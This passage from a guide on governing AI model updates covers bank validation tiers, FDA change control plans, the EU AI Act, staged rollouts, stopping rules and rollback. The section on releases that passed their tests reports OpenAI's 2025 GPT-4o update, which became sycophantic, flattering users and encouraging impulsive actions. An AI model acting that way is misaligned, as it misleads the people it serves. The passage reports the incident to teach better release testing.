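Critics argue that validating a new model protects customers from its mistakes but leaves them exposed to the old model's mistakes in the meantime. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that SR 11-7 suited models whose behaviour a bank could fully understand in advance, while fraud tools adapt to new threats and suppliers update their models continuously. Wolters Kluwer considers annual validation too slow for fraud detection and recommends revalidating when the detection rate falls.

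Banks are also short of reviewers. A 2024 survey by RMA, a risk managers' association, found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. In Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that validating unimportant models takes up scarce staff. Half of the banks in Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) say governance and compliance barriers limit what they get from AI. Banks have an interest in lighter rules, so these complaints are weak evidence by themselves.

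In the earlier cost example, an independent review of each new adapter takes 160 hours and costs $24,000. If the review also delays the release by four weeks, the bank runs an older model throughout the ten-week cycle. This costs another $8,000 a week, or $80,000 in total, which is more than three times the cost of the review itself.

| Delay caused by the review | Total cost per release | Reduction in the chance of a $250,000 failure needed to break even |
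|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | 10 percentage points |
| One week | $44,000 | 18 percentage points |
| Four weeks | $104,000 | 42 percentage points |

A review is unlikely to reduce the chance of failure by 42 percentage points if the bank has already done thorough regression testing, so on these figures, a four-week review of every routine retrain would do more harm than good.

The strongest reply is that some failures cost far more than $250,000, a figure that assumes someone notices the fault after 25 extra missed scams. A version that stops recognising scams against customers who write in a second language could go unnoticed for a year. If such a failure cost $2.5 million, the four-week review would need to reduce its chance by only about 4 percentage points to justify the review's cost. Engineers are also poorly placed to find this kind of fault, since they chose the tests that missed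 it.

Bankers disagree about whether validation can find the faults in a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose base model such as the one behind Copilot. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that nobody can validate one. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk manager at Citi, concedes that this is difficult with traditional methods but wants banks to validate both the generative system and each application before use. He expects validation to expose weaknesses that banks can then address with other controls, such as human review and a library of approved prompts. Sharma bases his proposal on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how many faults validation found.

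The two positions differ less than they seem to. The hypothetical bank can measure how well the detector finds scams in its own customers' messages, even though it can't establish everything its base model might do. It can also reuse much of that work for later releases. If a validator finds that the release set still contains labels from a withdrawn policy, correcting them improves the test of every later version. The bank can therefore examine its data, training method and tests in depth once a year, then spend a few days checking each retrain that uses them.

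### A change table for the bank

A bank should classify a change by what it could affect, because the size of the edit is a poor guide, and its classes should cover the whole system. iason's *Model Risk* (2026) summarises an Alan Turing Institute report on adapting SR 11-7 and SS1/23 to generative AI, along with related advice that a bank govern the entire workflow as one object, record each component, and feed suppliers' updates into its inventory and validation schedule. Informa Connect recommends immediate reassessment after prompt changes, unannounced supplier updates, new types of input and gradual expansion of a system's use.

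The table applies these ideas to the running example. The times are targets for approval once testing is complete.

| Tier | Typical changes | Checks before release | Who approves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Correcting a fee in a product sheet; adding a blocked merchant | Dated questions on that product and similar ones, or test payments for the rule | The content's owner and a second member of staff | Same day |
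| Standard | Scheduled adapter retrain with the same base model, method and data sources; new wording in the prompt | Every layer of the release set; comparison with the current version and a fixed early one; a validator reads the negative flips | The model's owner and the validator | One week |
| Material | New base model or snapshot; new training method; letting the system act without human review; changing the release tests or margins | Full validation of design, data and tests, then a period running alongside the old version | A committee that includes fraud, compliance and model risk staff | Four to six weeks |

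A rewritten policy could fall into any tier, so the bank needs a numerical threshold. It might treat a policy change as material if it alters the right answer for more than 5% of archived messages. The earlier change to the policy on payments to strangers affected up to 900 of 9,000 archived messages, so it would be material if staff found that more than 450 needed a new label. The European Union's AI Act uses a different threshold, "substantial modification", for the systems it classes as high-risk.

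A standard change becomes material if it fails any layer of the tests, or if the negative flips have something in common, such as the same type of scam. The owner can't avoid the material tier by splitting a large change into several small ones, because the validator compares each release with a fixed early version as well as the latest one. The bank also fully validates the model every year, even if every release has been standard.

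Urgent changes need a faster approval route. When fraud staff identify a new scam and want to describe it in the prompt that afternoon, they can't wait a week. The bank can run the automated tests within hours and release the new prompt while keeping the old one running alongside it. Until the validator has finished, the system flags a message if either prompt would, so the new wording can add alerts but not remove any. If the new prompt is badly written, the bank may have to deal with more false alarms, which cost about $4 each in analysts' time, but it will still catch any scam that the old prompt would have caught.

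## Changes approved in advance: medical devices, medicines and the EU AI Act

A bank can decide for itself which changes to a model are minor, but a medical device maker often can't. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 supplements, which are submissions for changes to an approved device, for the 1,678 devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review by the end of 2024. That is about 32 per device. Approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year, so a retrained model could be out of date before any patient benefited from it.

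A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids some of this delay. The maker describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release any change that follows the plan without a new submission. This resembles the standard tier in the bank's change table, where a validator approves the method once and then checks each retrain against it. Congress passed a law allowing these plans for every kind of device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) gives the FDA's current advice for AI devices.

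### How a plan works

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a language model that reads patients' messages and flags those that need an answer the same day. The supplier fine-tuned a downloadable base model and wants to retrain the adapter twice a year, as patients start to mention new drugs and symptoms. Its plan would have three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The supplier lists each change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a "limited number" of changes, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). The supplier also states how often it will make each change, whether the change happens automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital gets the same version. Here, engineers would retrain the adapter every six months and send one version to all hospitals.
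2. **Modification protocol.** This covers how the supplier will collect and label data, retrain the model, test it, and release it and tell users. Each change needs its own test methods and pass marks. The supplier might require a new version to catch at least 95% of urgent messages and to be no more than 3 points worse than the authorised version.
3. **Impact assessment.** The supplier weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks. If most new training messages come from city hospitals, for example, the model may get worse at messages from rural patients, so the protocol should test the two groups separately.

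Carvalho and colleagues describe three kinds of change that usually suit a plan. A maker can improve measured performance by retraining on new data, add or alter the device's inputs and the equipment it works with, or change aspects of its use and performance, such as how well it works for a particular group of patients. All three must stay within the device's intended use. For example, the supplier's plan could allow the device to accept messages in Spanish, but not to start suggesting diagnoses.

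When an update is ready, the supplier checks that the plan lists the change, that engineers followed the plan's methods, and that the results met the plan's pass marks. If so, the supplier records the change and releases it. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, which usually require a new submission, as FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance. If the plan requires a catch rate of 95% and the new version reaches 94%, the supplier can't simply lower the pass mark, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

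Each plan is also specific to one authorised version of the device. If the supplier makes a significant change outside the plan, it must get the plan authorised again for the changed device.

One FDA rule limits the build-up of small losses. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan. The bank's comparison of each release with a fixed early version has a similar effect.

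### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve is an imaging model, not a language model, but its maker published the full test results for its update, which is rare. It analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report the update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The team includes staff of IMVARIA, the maker, which has an interest in a good result.

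The first version used only the scan. The second version adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a deep breath), and combines the two networks' results. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Difference | 95% interval |
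|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged (sensitivity) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Patients without it whom it cleared (specificity) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Both intervals include zero, so the gains could be due to chance. The new version found three more cases and raised three fewer false alarms. It still passed because the plan required only that it be less than 10 points worse, and both intervals lie well above −10.

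The study also reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, but the test seems to have compared how many patients each version flagged (63 in both cases), not how accurate each version was. The published percentages imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients and that the new version was right about eight of them. Applying the test to accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is more favourable to the update but still not significant.

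The 10-point margin is generous. A version with a true sensitivity of 32% would be within it, yet would miss more than a fifth of the patients the old version catches. IMVARIA set the margin before the test, but based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for the old version's performance, which is 31% for sensitivity, so the margin reflects how imprecise the first study was. A smaller first study would have had a wider interval and so justified an even more lenient margin, but having less evidence about the old version is not a good reason to accept a worse new one. The plan also set fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, so performance could not keep falling indefinitely over a series of updates.

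The old model remains in service as a fallback for patients with no breathing measurement on record, so hospitals do not have to collect new data before installing the update. The system used the old model for 29 of the 300 patients. Both versions therefore gave identical answers for those 29, and only the other 271 tested the new network. The update did not help among patients with well-preserved lung function, where Fibresolve is weakest, and both versions found only 11.8% of cases in that group.

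The researchers did not train the new version on these patients, but they had already tested the first version on them, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not a new external validation. The patients came from two American centres, were 86% white, and entered the source registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so a good result on this group can't show that the model suits today's scanners or patients.

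If IMVARIA tests every later version on the same 300 people, this test set will also wear out, as described earlier. A stronger plan would be to keep the old group for comparing versions and add a fresh group for each release. The fresh group could be fairly small if it only had to reveal a large drop in performance.

### Why few makers have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these plans, 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Most makers that described how they would notify users relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 30% planned to contact customers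 directly. A hospital could easily miss a change to the label or instructions and not realise that its software had changed.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding makers back. The authorisation process seemed open to makers with different levels of experience, which suggests that smaller companies can manage it too. Timing is probably part of the reason, since the FDA did not finalise its first guidance until December 2024, when many of these devices were already under review or on sale. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of that year. If the two counts are comparable, almost two thirds of the 43 plans date from 2025.

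The limits of the plans may also put makers off. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan covers only changes the maker can predict at the time of application, and that its flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A maker also pays to write the plan before it knows whether it will need the changes. A maker that expects a single update in three years may find an ordinary submission simpler. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations, for example by asking makers who decided against a plan.

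### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider is the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name. Before release, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), it must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

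Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

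The exception fits a model that learns while in use better than one that engineers retrain every few months. But the definition excludes changes the provider planned, so a planned retrain should not need a new assessment under either provision.

Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU device law. Until official standards resolve this, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. Read literally, this would include almost any update worth making. For instance, Fibresolve's small gain in sensitivity would count unless its maker had planned for it. A provider can reduce the problem by documenting an acceptable range, such as a catch rate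 of between 95% and 100%, instead of a single figure.

### When the rules apply, and to whom

These requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The original general date was August 2026.

In finance, the stand-alone group includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It leaves out systems for business credit and for car or home insurance, and it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The hypothetical bank's scam detector would therefore not be high-risk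 even if the bank used it for customers in the EU, but a loan-assessment tool built on the same base model would be high-risk.

A new conformity assessment would also be less work for a lender than for a device maker. Device makers usually need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems currently need outside assessors, so a lender or insurer does its own assessment. That work would overlap heavily with the validation it already does.

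The 2026 regulation also clarifies a grace period that could discourage updates. If a high-risk system is lawfully in service before the relevant date, its provider can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, all of them apply. A lender whose credit model went live in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements by leaving the design alone, even as the model went out of date.

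The regulation's explanation of the grace period does not specify whether retraining with the same method on newer data changes the design. Replacing the base model more clearly would. Lenders that plan to do so around that time should budget for full compliance, and should not keep a stale model longer just to benefit from the grace period.

### The proposed reform of EU device law

Device makers in Europe must also follow the Medical Device Regulation. An update can count as a significant change under the regulation and require a new assessment, so many makers sell a fixed model and do not update it, according to Freyer and colleagues.

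In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the regulation. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the idea but consider it incomplete. The plans would not cover a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data in ways nobody specified, or an agent that consults a medical database whose contents change. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and the researchers expect adoption in 2027 or 2028.

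The Commission also wanted to stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Lawmakers rejected this in the 2026 regulation, but allowed the Commission to limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to do so. For now, a device maker that wants to plan changes in Europe has to prepare for both device law and the AI Act, and only the AI Act provides for planned changes.

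### Medicines manufacturing and draft Annex 22

Drug makers face a stricter proposal in Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which factories must follow when they make medicines. The draft covers "critical" uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only static models, which do not change while in use, that always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

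The draft bars models that change in use, but a manufacturer could still retrain a static model outside production, test it and install it as a new version. Language models can't be updated this way because the draft excludes them by name, including the small ones that gave identical output in every run of the IBM tests described earlier.

The draft is not yet in force and may change. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents opposed a ban on particular technologies and wanted rules based on the risk of each use. In the summer of 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop where it asked experts how manufacturers could validate a model that adapts and keep safeguards effective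 when the model behind them changes, according to EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*. The agency had expected to finish the annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the planned date.

For less critical work, the draft would allow generative AI if qualified people check that its output is suitable. The Pharmaceutical Online article, by a compliance consultant, describes a case in which such checks failed. A drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious manufacturing faults were. Each rating looked plausible to the person checking it, and the quality team approved them all. When the consultant and the company compared several months of results by site, they found that no fault at one packaging site had been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from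 a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely appeared in the packaging site's reports.

In this case, the company had changed where it used the tool but not the model itself, and its change control had not counted the new location as a change. The company now requires a formal assessment before using the tool at any site the model was not trained on. A supplier that writes a PCCP should likewise treat each new kind of hospital or patient group as a change that needs its own tests.

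### Could a plan cover a new base model?

The supplier of the message-flagging tool will eventually want to replace its base model as well as retrain the adapter. The FDA's published criteria don't obviously rule out such a replacement. Fibresolve's plan allowed IMVARIA to add a neural network, which is a bigger change than retraining. But IMVARIA trained that network itself, on data it knew, and kept the old one running alongside it.

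A new base model is harder to plan for because the supplier usually can't describe the data that went into it and can't properly assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. The table's judgements of what a plan could cover are based on the FDA's criteria, but the agency decides case by case.

| Change to the message-flagging tool | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the adapter on the same base model | Yes | The supplier can specify the data, method and pass marks |
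| Accepting messages in Spanish | Probably | The supplier can name the change and test it separately |
| Moving to a named base model that is already available | Possibly | The supplier can study the new model before it writes the plan |
| Moving to whichever base model comes out next | Unlikely | Nobody can yet describe the change or its risks |
| A base model that its developer changes without notice | No | The supplier can't test the change before it reaches patients |
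| Suggesting diagnoses | No | This changes the intended use |

The case for letting the plan cover a named replacement model is strongest when the tool's output is narrow. This tool returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", so the supplier can compare both versions' outputs with staff labels on thousands of messages. A tool that writes medical advice can fail in ways that the plan's tests don't cover, so it should go back to the regulator when its base model changes.

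Even for the narrow tool, the plan should require a larger test for a new base model than for a new adapter. Suppose retraining the adapter flips 5% of the answers on urgent messages and a new base model flips 15%. With a margin of 3 points, the formula given earlier for paired tests gives a sample of about 440 urgent messages for the adapter and 1,300 for the base model. If the supplier can't collect 1,300, it could leave base model changes out of the plan and make a new submission when it needs to replace the model.

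Khan and Saeed discuss a related case under European rules, in which a developer retrains the base model behind a tool that advises patients how urgently they need care. They would treat the retraining as a substantial modification if it changed clinically relevant performance. The tool's provider would then retest the tool on different groups of patients and on the most dangerous symptoms, and go back to the last validated version until the reassessment was complete. The provider can go back only if it controls which version is running, so it should name a fixed snapshot of the base model in its technical documentation and its contract with the developer.

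## Releasing a new version and returning to the old one

An approved version has passed its tests on stored messages but has not yet handled a live one. The bank can limit the harm from any faults the tests missed by releasing the version in four stages:

1. **Parallel running.** Both versions process every message, but staff and customers see only the old version's output.
2. **A small live share.** The new version takes over for a fixed share of customers.
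3. **Wider steps.** The bank raises the share to half and then to everyone, unless a stopping rule applies.
4. **Standby.** The old version stays loaded for several weeks in case the bank needs it.

### Parallel running

Live inputs can differ from the ones engineers saved for testing. Emano Flow, an American phone app, estimates how fast a patient urinates from the sound. Its maker trained and validated the models on audio with 44,100 samples a second. *FDA recall Z-2777-2026* (2026) reports that the app captured patients' audio at 48,000 from 22 March to 29 May 2026, and that the resulting error in the time scale usually made it overestimate flow and volume. This could make a weak flow look normal. Comparing live recordings with the validation data would have revealed the fault, which more tests on the stored audio would have missed.

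The bank's test set might contain clean text, while live messages include email headers or are cut off at a length limit. Parallel running exposes these differences and shows whether the new version is fast enough at busy times.

It is also a good way to find scams that the new version misses, because staff already investigate whatever the old version flags. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages a month, including 100 scams, and the old version misses 15 of them. If the new version misses 30, the old version caught at least 15 of those, so staff would find one about every two days. The 40 hours of staff time in the earlier cost example is enough to read 600 messages on which the versions disagree.

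Parallel running can't show how people would respond to the new version, because they see only the old version's replies. A customer's second message might have been different if the new version had answered the first.

### How many cases a small share needs

Companies often start with 1% of traffic. To find out whether the new version's error rate has doubled, the bank needs enough cases for the old version to have made about nine errors:

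cases needed = 9 / old error rate

The bank stops the release if the new version makes 15 errors within that number of cases. This rule has about a 4% chance of stopping a version as good as the old one, and about an 80% chance of stopping a version with twice the error rate. The table applies the rule to the bank's 10,000 messages a month.

| Error | Old version's rate | Cases needed | Time at a 1% share | Time at a 10% share |
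|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong format | 5% | 180 | 8 weeks | 6 days |
| Draft that staff have to correct | 2% | 450 | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |
| Missed scam | 0.15% of all messages | 6,000 | 5 years | 6 months |

A 1% share is therefore too small for this bank, because the next ten-weekly release would be due before the bank could detect a doubled rate of faulty drafts. At that share, a bank with a million messages a month would have the 450 cases in less than two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 1% would have been five million people.

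The hypothetical bank could run both versions in parallel for a week, release the new one to 10% of customers for two weeks, and then widen the release. It should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that nobody gets two styles of reply in one conversation. It can save time by starting the parallel run while the validator is reading the negative flips, since customers don't see the new version's output during that run. In the earlier example, each week of delay costs $20,000 per release.

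### Releases that passed their tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction.

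OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial relied on measures such as ratings and usage, and people tend to like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so the trial partly measured what the training had optimised. The bank could make the same mistake, since a customer eager to pay a fake investment firm may give top marks to a reply saying the payment looks fine. The bank should judge its trial by staff corrections and confirmed scams, and treat customer ratings as secondary.

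OpenAI now lets testers' judgement block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together, so firms should test the finished version as well as its parts.

Gradual release can also make a fault harder to trace. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding tool in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model's weights. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The third added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation.

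The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most of their sessions. The instruction on length showed no harm in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, gradual rollouts and more staff use of the exact version that customers have. For the bank, the simplest precaution is to release one change at a time.

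Some faults don't appear until conditions change. Upstart, an American lending platform, introduced a credit model called Model 22 in May 2025. That summer, its model responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer loans, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter. The chief executive said the model had been "overreacting", according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Investors sued in April 2026, alleging that executives had misled them about the model's accuracy, according to Banking Dive. This was a conventional credit model, but a two-week trial of a language model would be just as unlikely to reveal a fault that only an economic shock triggers, so monitoring has to continue after the release is complete.

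### Writing the stopping rules

The bank should write its stopping rules before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer from retrieved documents, sorts its measures into three groups. Failing a "block" measure stops the release, failing a "review" measure sends it to a person, and "observe" measures have no effect on the decision. The most serious failures, such as leaking personal data, block the release whatever the firm's settings. If evidence is missing, the result is "manual review" or "not evaluable" rather than a pass.

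One blocked answer is enough to stop a release under this design. That suits failures the bank can't tolerate, but ordinary mistakes need a count. The bank's rules might be:

- **Stop immediately** if the new version tells any customer to move savings to a "safe account".
- **Stop** at the 15th draft that staff have to correct, if it comes within the first 450. Staff can check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the limit applies to the whole trial.
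- **Pause** if the new version misses three confirmed scams of the same type that the old version caught.
- **Pause** if a senior fraud analyst thinks something is wrong, even if every measure looks good.
- **Do not widen the release** until staff have judged 450 drafts.

The rules should name the person who can stop the release without a committee's permission. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, recommends setting separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping a tool, and suspending the tool temporarily when safety is at risk.

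### Recording versions and keeping the old one ready

The bank needs a record of every part of the system, both to explain past answers and to return to an earlier version. *TumorBoard* (2026), a research system in which several AI agents advise on brain cancer cases, logs the retrieved documents, the random seed and the agents' messages for each run, along with hashes of the model and prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. A similar record for the bank might look like this.

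| Component | What to record | What to do when returning to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and adapter | Snapshot name, file hashes | Restore both |
| Prompt and settings | Full text, temperature, amount of reasoning | Restore with the adapter |
| Documents and search index | Versions, passages supplied for each reply | Keep today's facts |
| Fixed rules | Code version | Keep, unless a rule caused the fault |
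| Serving software | Version and configuration | Restore if it caused the fault |
| Grader | Snapshot and instructions | Use the same one for both versions |

Serving software, which runs the model, is easy to overlook. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice from Anthropic about a faulty upgrade to its serving software. The upgrade reduced the quality of some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed it. A record of the model's name alone would not have explained those answers. Kübler and colleagues found that identical runs can differ, so even a complete record may not reproduce an answer exactly. The bank should therefore store the reply as well.

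When the bank returns to an old adapter, it should also restore that adapter's prompt, because engineers tune a prompt to a particular model. It should keep the current documents, because restoring the whole system as it stood in November 2025 would bring back the old £85,000 deposit limit. But nobody has tested the old adapter with today's documents, so the bank should put its dated questions to the standby version every morning as well as to the live one.

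Returning to the old version can be slow because firms often shut down its computing capacity as the new one takes over, then have to rebuild it during the emergency, according to an engineer's account, *Model Rollback Velocity* (Pan, 2026). The bank should keep enough capacity for the old version to take all its traffic until the standby period ends. It should also tell staff when it switches back, because users who have adjusted how much they check the new version may check the old one too little or too much (Pan, 2026, *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code*).

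A rollback doesn't correct answers already given. Emano Flow's maker had to give care teams corrected results for almost ten weeks of recordings. If a faulty version gave customers the wrong fee, the bank can use its version record to find all of them.

### Separate decisions about the new and old versions

Comparing a new version with the old one can show which is better, but both may be unsafe. AEGIS, a system that Afdideh and colleagues designed for medical models, therefore makes two separate decisions whenever engineers retrain a model. It decides whether to release the new version, and raises an alarm if the version in use seems to be at risk.

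For the release decision, AEGIS scores the new version on a fixed set of patients whose data engineers never use for training. It then works down a list of conditions and stops at the first one that applies. The conditions below are from a test on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

| Order | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | The new version catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases |
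| 2 | Clinical review | It catches fewer than 66%, clears fewer than 60% of patients without sepsis, or catches over 1.5 points fewer cases than the first approved version |
| 3 | Conditional approval, with extra monitoring | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or checks on fairness or explanations raise a concern |
| 4 | Approve | None of the above |

For its alarm, AEGIS runs the version in use on the newest batch of patients. The alarm goes off if that version catches fewer than 65% of cases or does clearly worse than it did on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs in the batch have shifted.

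Afdideh and colleagues retrained a conventional sepsis model ten times and tested each version on 4,067 patients. They deliberately distorted some of the later batches of data.

| Version | Newest data | Cases caught | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Same hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
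| 8 | 100 records with extreme readings | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Same hospital | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted readings and labels | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

AEGIS approved version 8 without review, although it caught fewer cases than version 7. Version 8 was also 2.6 points below the first version, which would normally require a clinical review, but AEGIS disregards that comparison when the alarm goes off. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk from the old version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That is reasonable if the new version handles the new conditions better, but an alarm about the old version is not evidence that it does. Before releasing a new version, the bank should have a person compare it with the old one on the newest cases.

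Version 10 is the critical case, because AEGIS rejected the new version while the old one was also failing. But in this test, the researchers had reversed 80% of the sepsis labels and 30% of the others in the newest batch, so the old version may have been right about many patients whose labels were wrong. If the bank sees both versions fail at once, it should check the data before concluding that neither is safe. It should also keep the suspect batch out of training. In this test, AEGIS added every batch to the training data, even when it rejected the new version.

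The second test used a network that outlines brain tumours on scans, scored by how closely its outlines matched those of experts (1 is a perfect match). Afdideh and colleagues switched off the two middle decisions, reasoning that surgeons and radiotherapists can't use a half-approved model. AEGIS rejected the first two retrained versions for scoring below 0.676 and approved the next five, whose scores rose from 0.690 to 0.742. The fifth was the first trained partly on scans taken before surgery, although the fixed test set contained only patients who had already been treated. As engineers added more of these scans, the next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected them all because they performed worse than the last approved version.

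One of those rejections came with an alarm because the score on new data had fallen from 0.910 to 0.900. But those scores came from two rejected versions tested on different batches, so the drop is weak evidence about the version in use. The rejections are more informative than the alarm, because if AEGIS had allowed a loss of 0.019 each time, it would have approved all five versions and the score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698. Each approved version becomes the standard for the next, so small losses can add up to the slow decline that Feng and colleagues warn about.

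Afdideh and colleagues present both tests as demonstrations of the decision rules, with illustrative thresholds, not as evidence that the models are fit for patients. AEGIS also measures drift only in the inputs, so it would not detect a rewritten policy.

### When neither version is safe

After a policy change, the old version can be unsafe even though it works exactly as before. Suppose the bank releases an adapter trained on the new policy about payments to people the customer has never met, and this adapter no longer recognizes calls from fake fraud departments. Returning to the old adapter would fix that fault but bring back the withdrawn policy. If a new law prompted the policy change, the old version's answers could be unlawful.

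The bank therefore needs a fallback that depends on neither version, and should measure how well it works. Afdideh and colleagues took their 65% minimum from published results for the simple scores that hospitals already use to spot sepsis. A model that falls below that minimum does worse than those scores, so the hospital may as well switch it off. The bank can find its own minimum by running its fixed rules on the release set. If the rules alone catch 50% of scams and the old version still catches 60%, the old version is worth keeping for cases the policy change doesn't affect.

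For the affected cases, the bank has three options:

A fixed rule can send fraud staff every message that mentions paying someone new. It will catch many harmless messages and miss some dangerous ones, so the bank should also add the new policy to the old version's prompt.

**Human handling.** In the earlier example, about a tenth of archived messages concerned payments to strangers. At four minutes each, staff would need 67 hours a month to read those 1,000 messages. Reading all 10,000 would take 667 hours, or about four full-time staff, and cost $40,000. If a missed scam costs $10,000, reading every message pays for itself when staff stop four scams that the rules alone would have missed. A bank with a million messages a month would need more than 400 people to read them all, so it would have to use rules to choose which ones staff read.

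**Suspension.** The bank can switch off the drafting model with little risk, because staff can write replies themselves or use approved templates. Suspending the scam detector is riskier, because customers would lose their warnings unless rule-based checks or staff took over. If a new version has passed its tests and only its validation is unfinished, limited early use may be safer than suspension, where the rules allow it.

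The bank should rehearse the fallback, for example by having staff handle one morning's messages without the model. This shows whether four minutes per message is realistic and whether enough people still know how to do the work.

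## When the supplier changes, retires or withdraws the model

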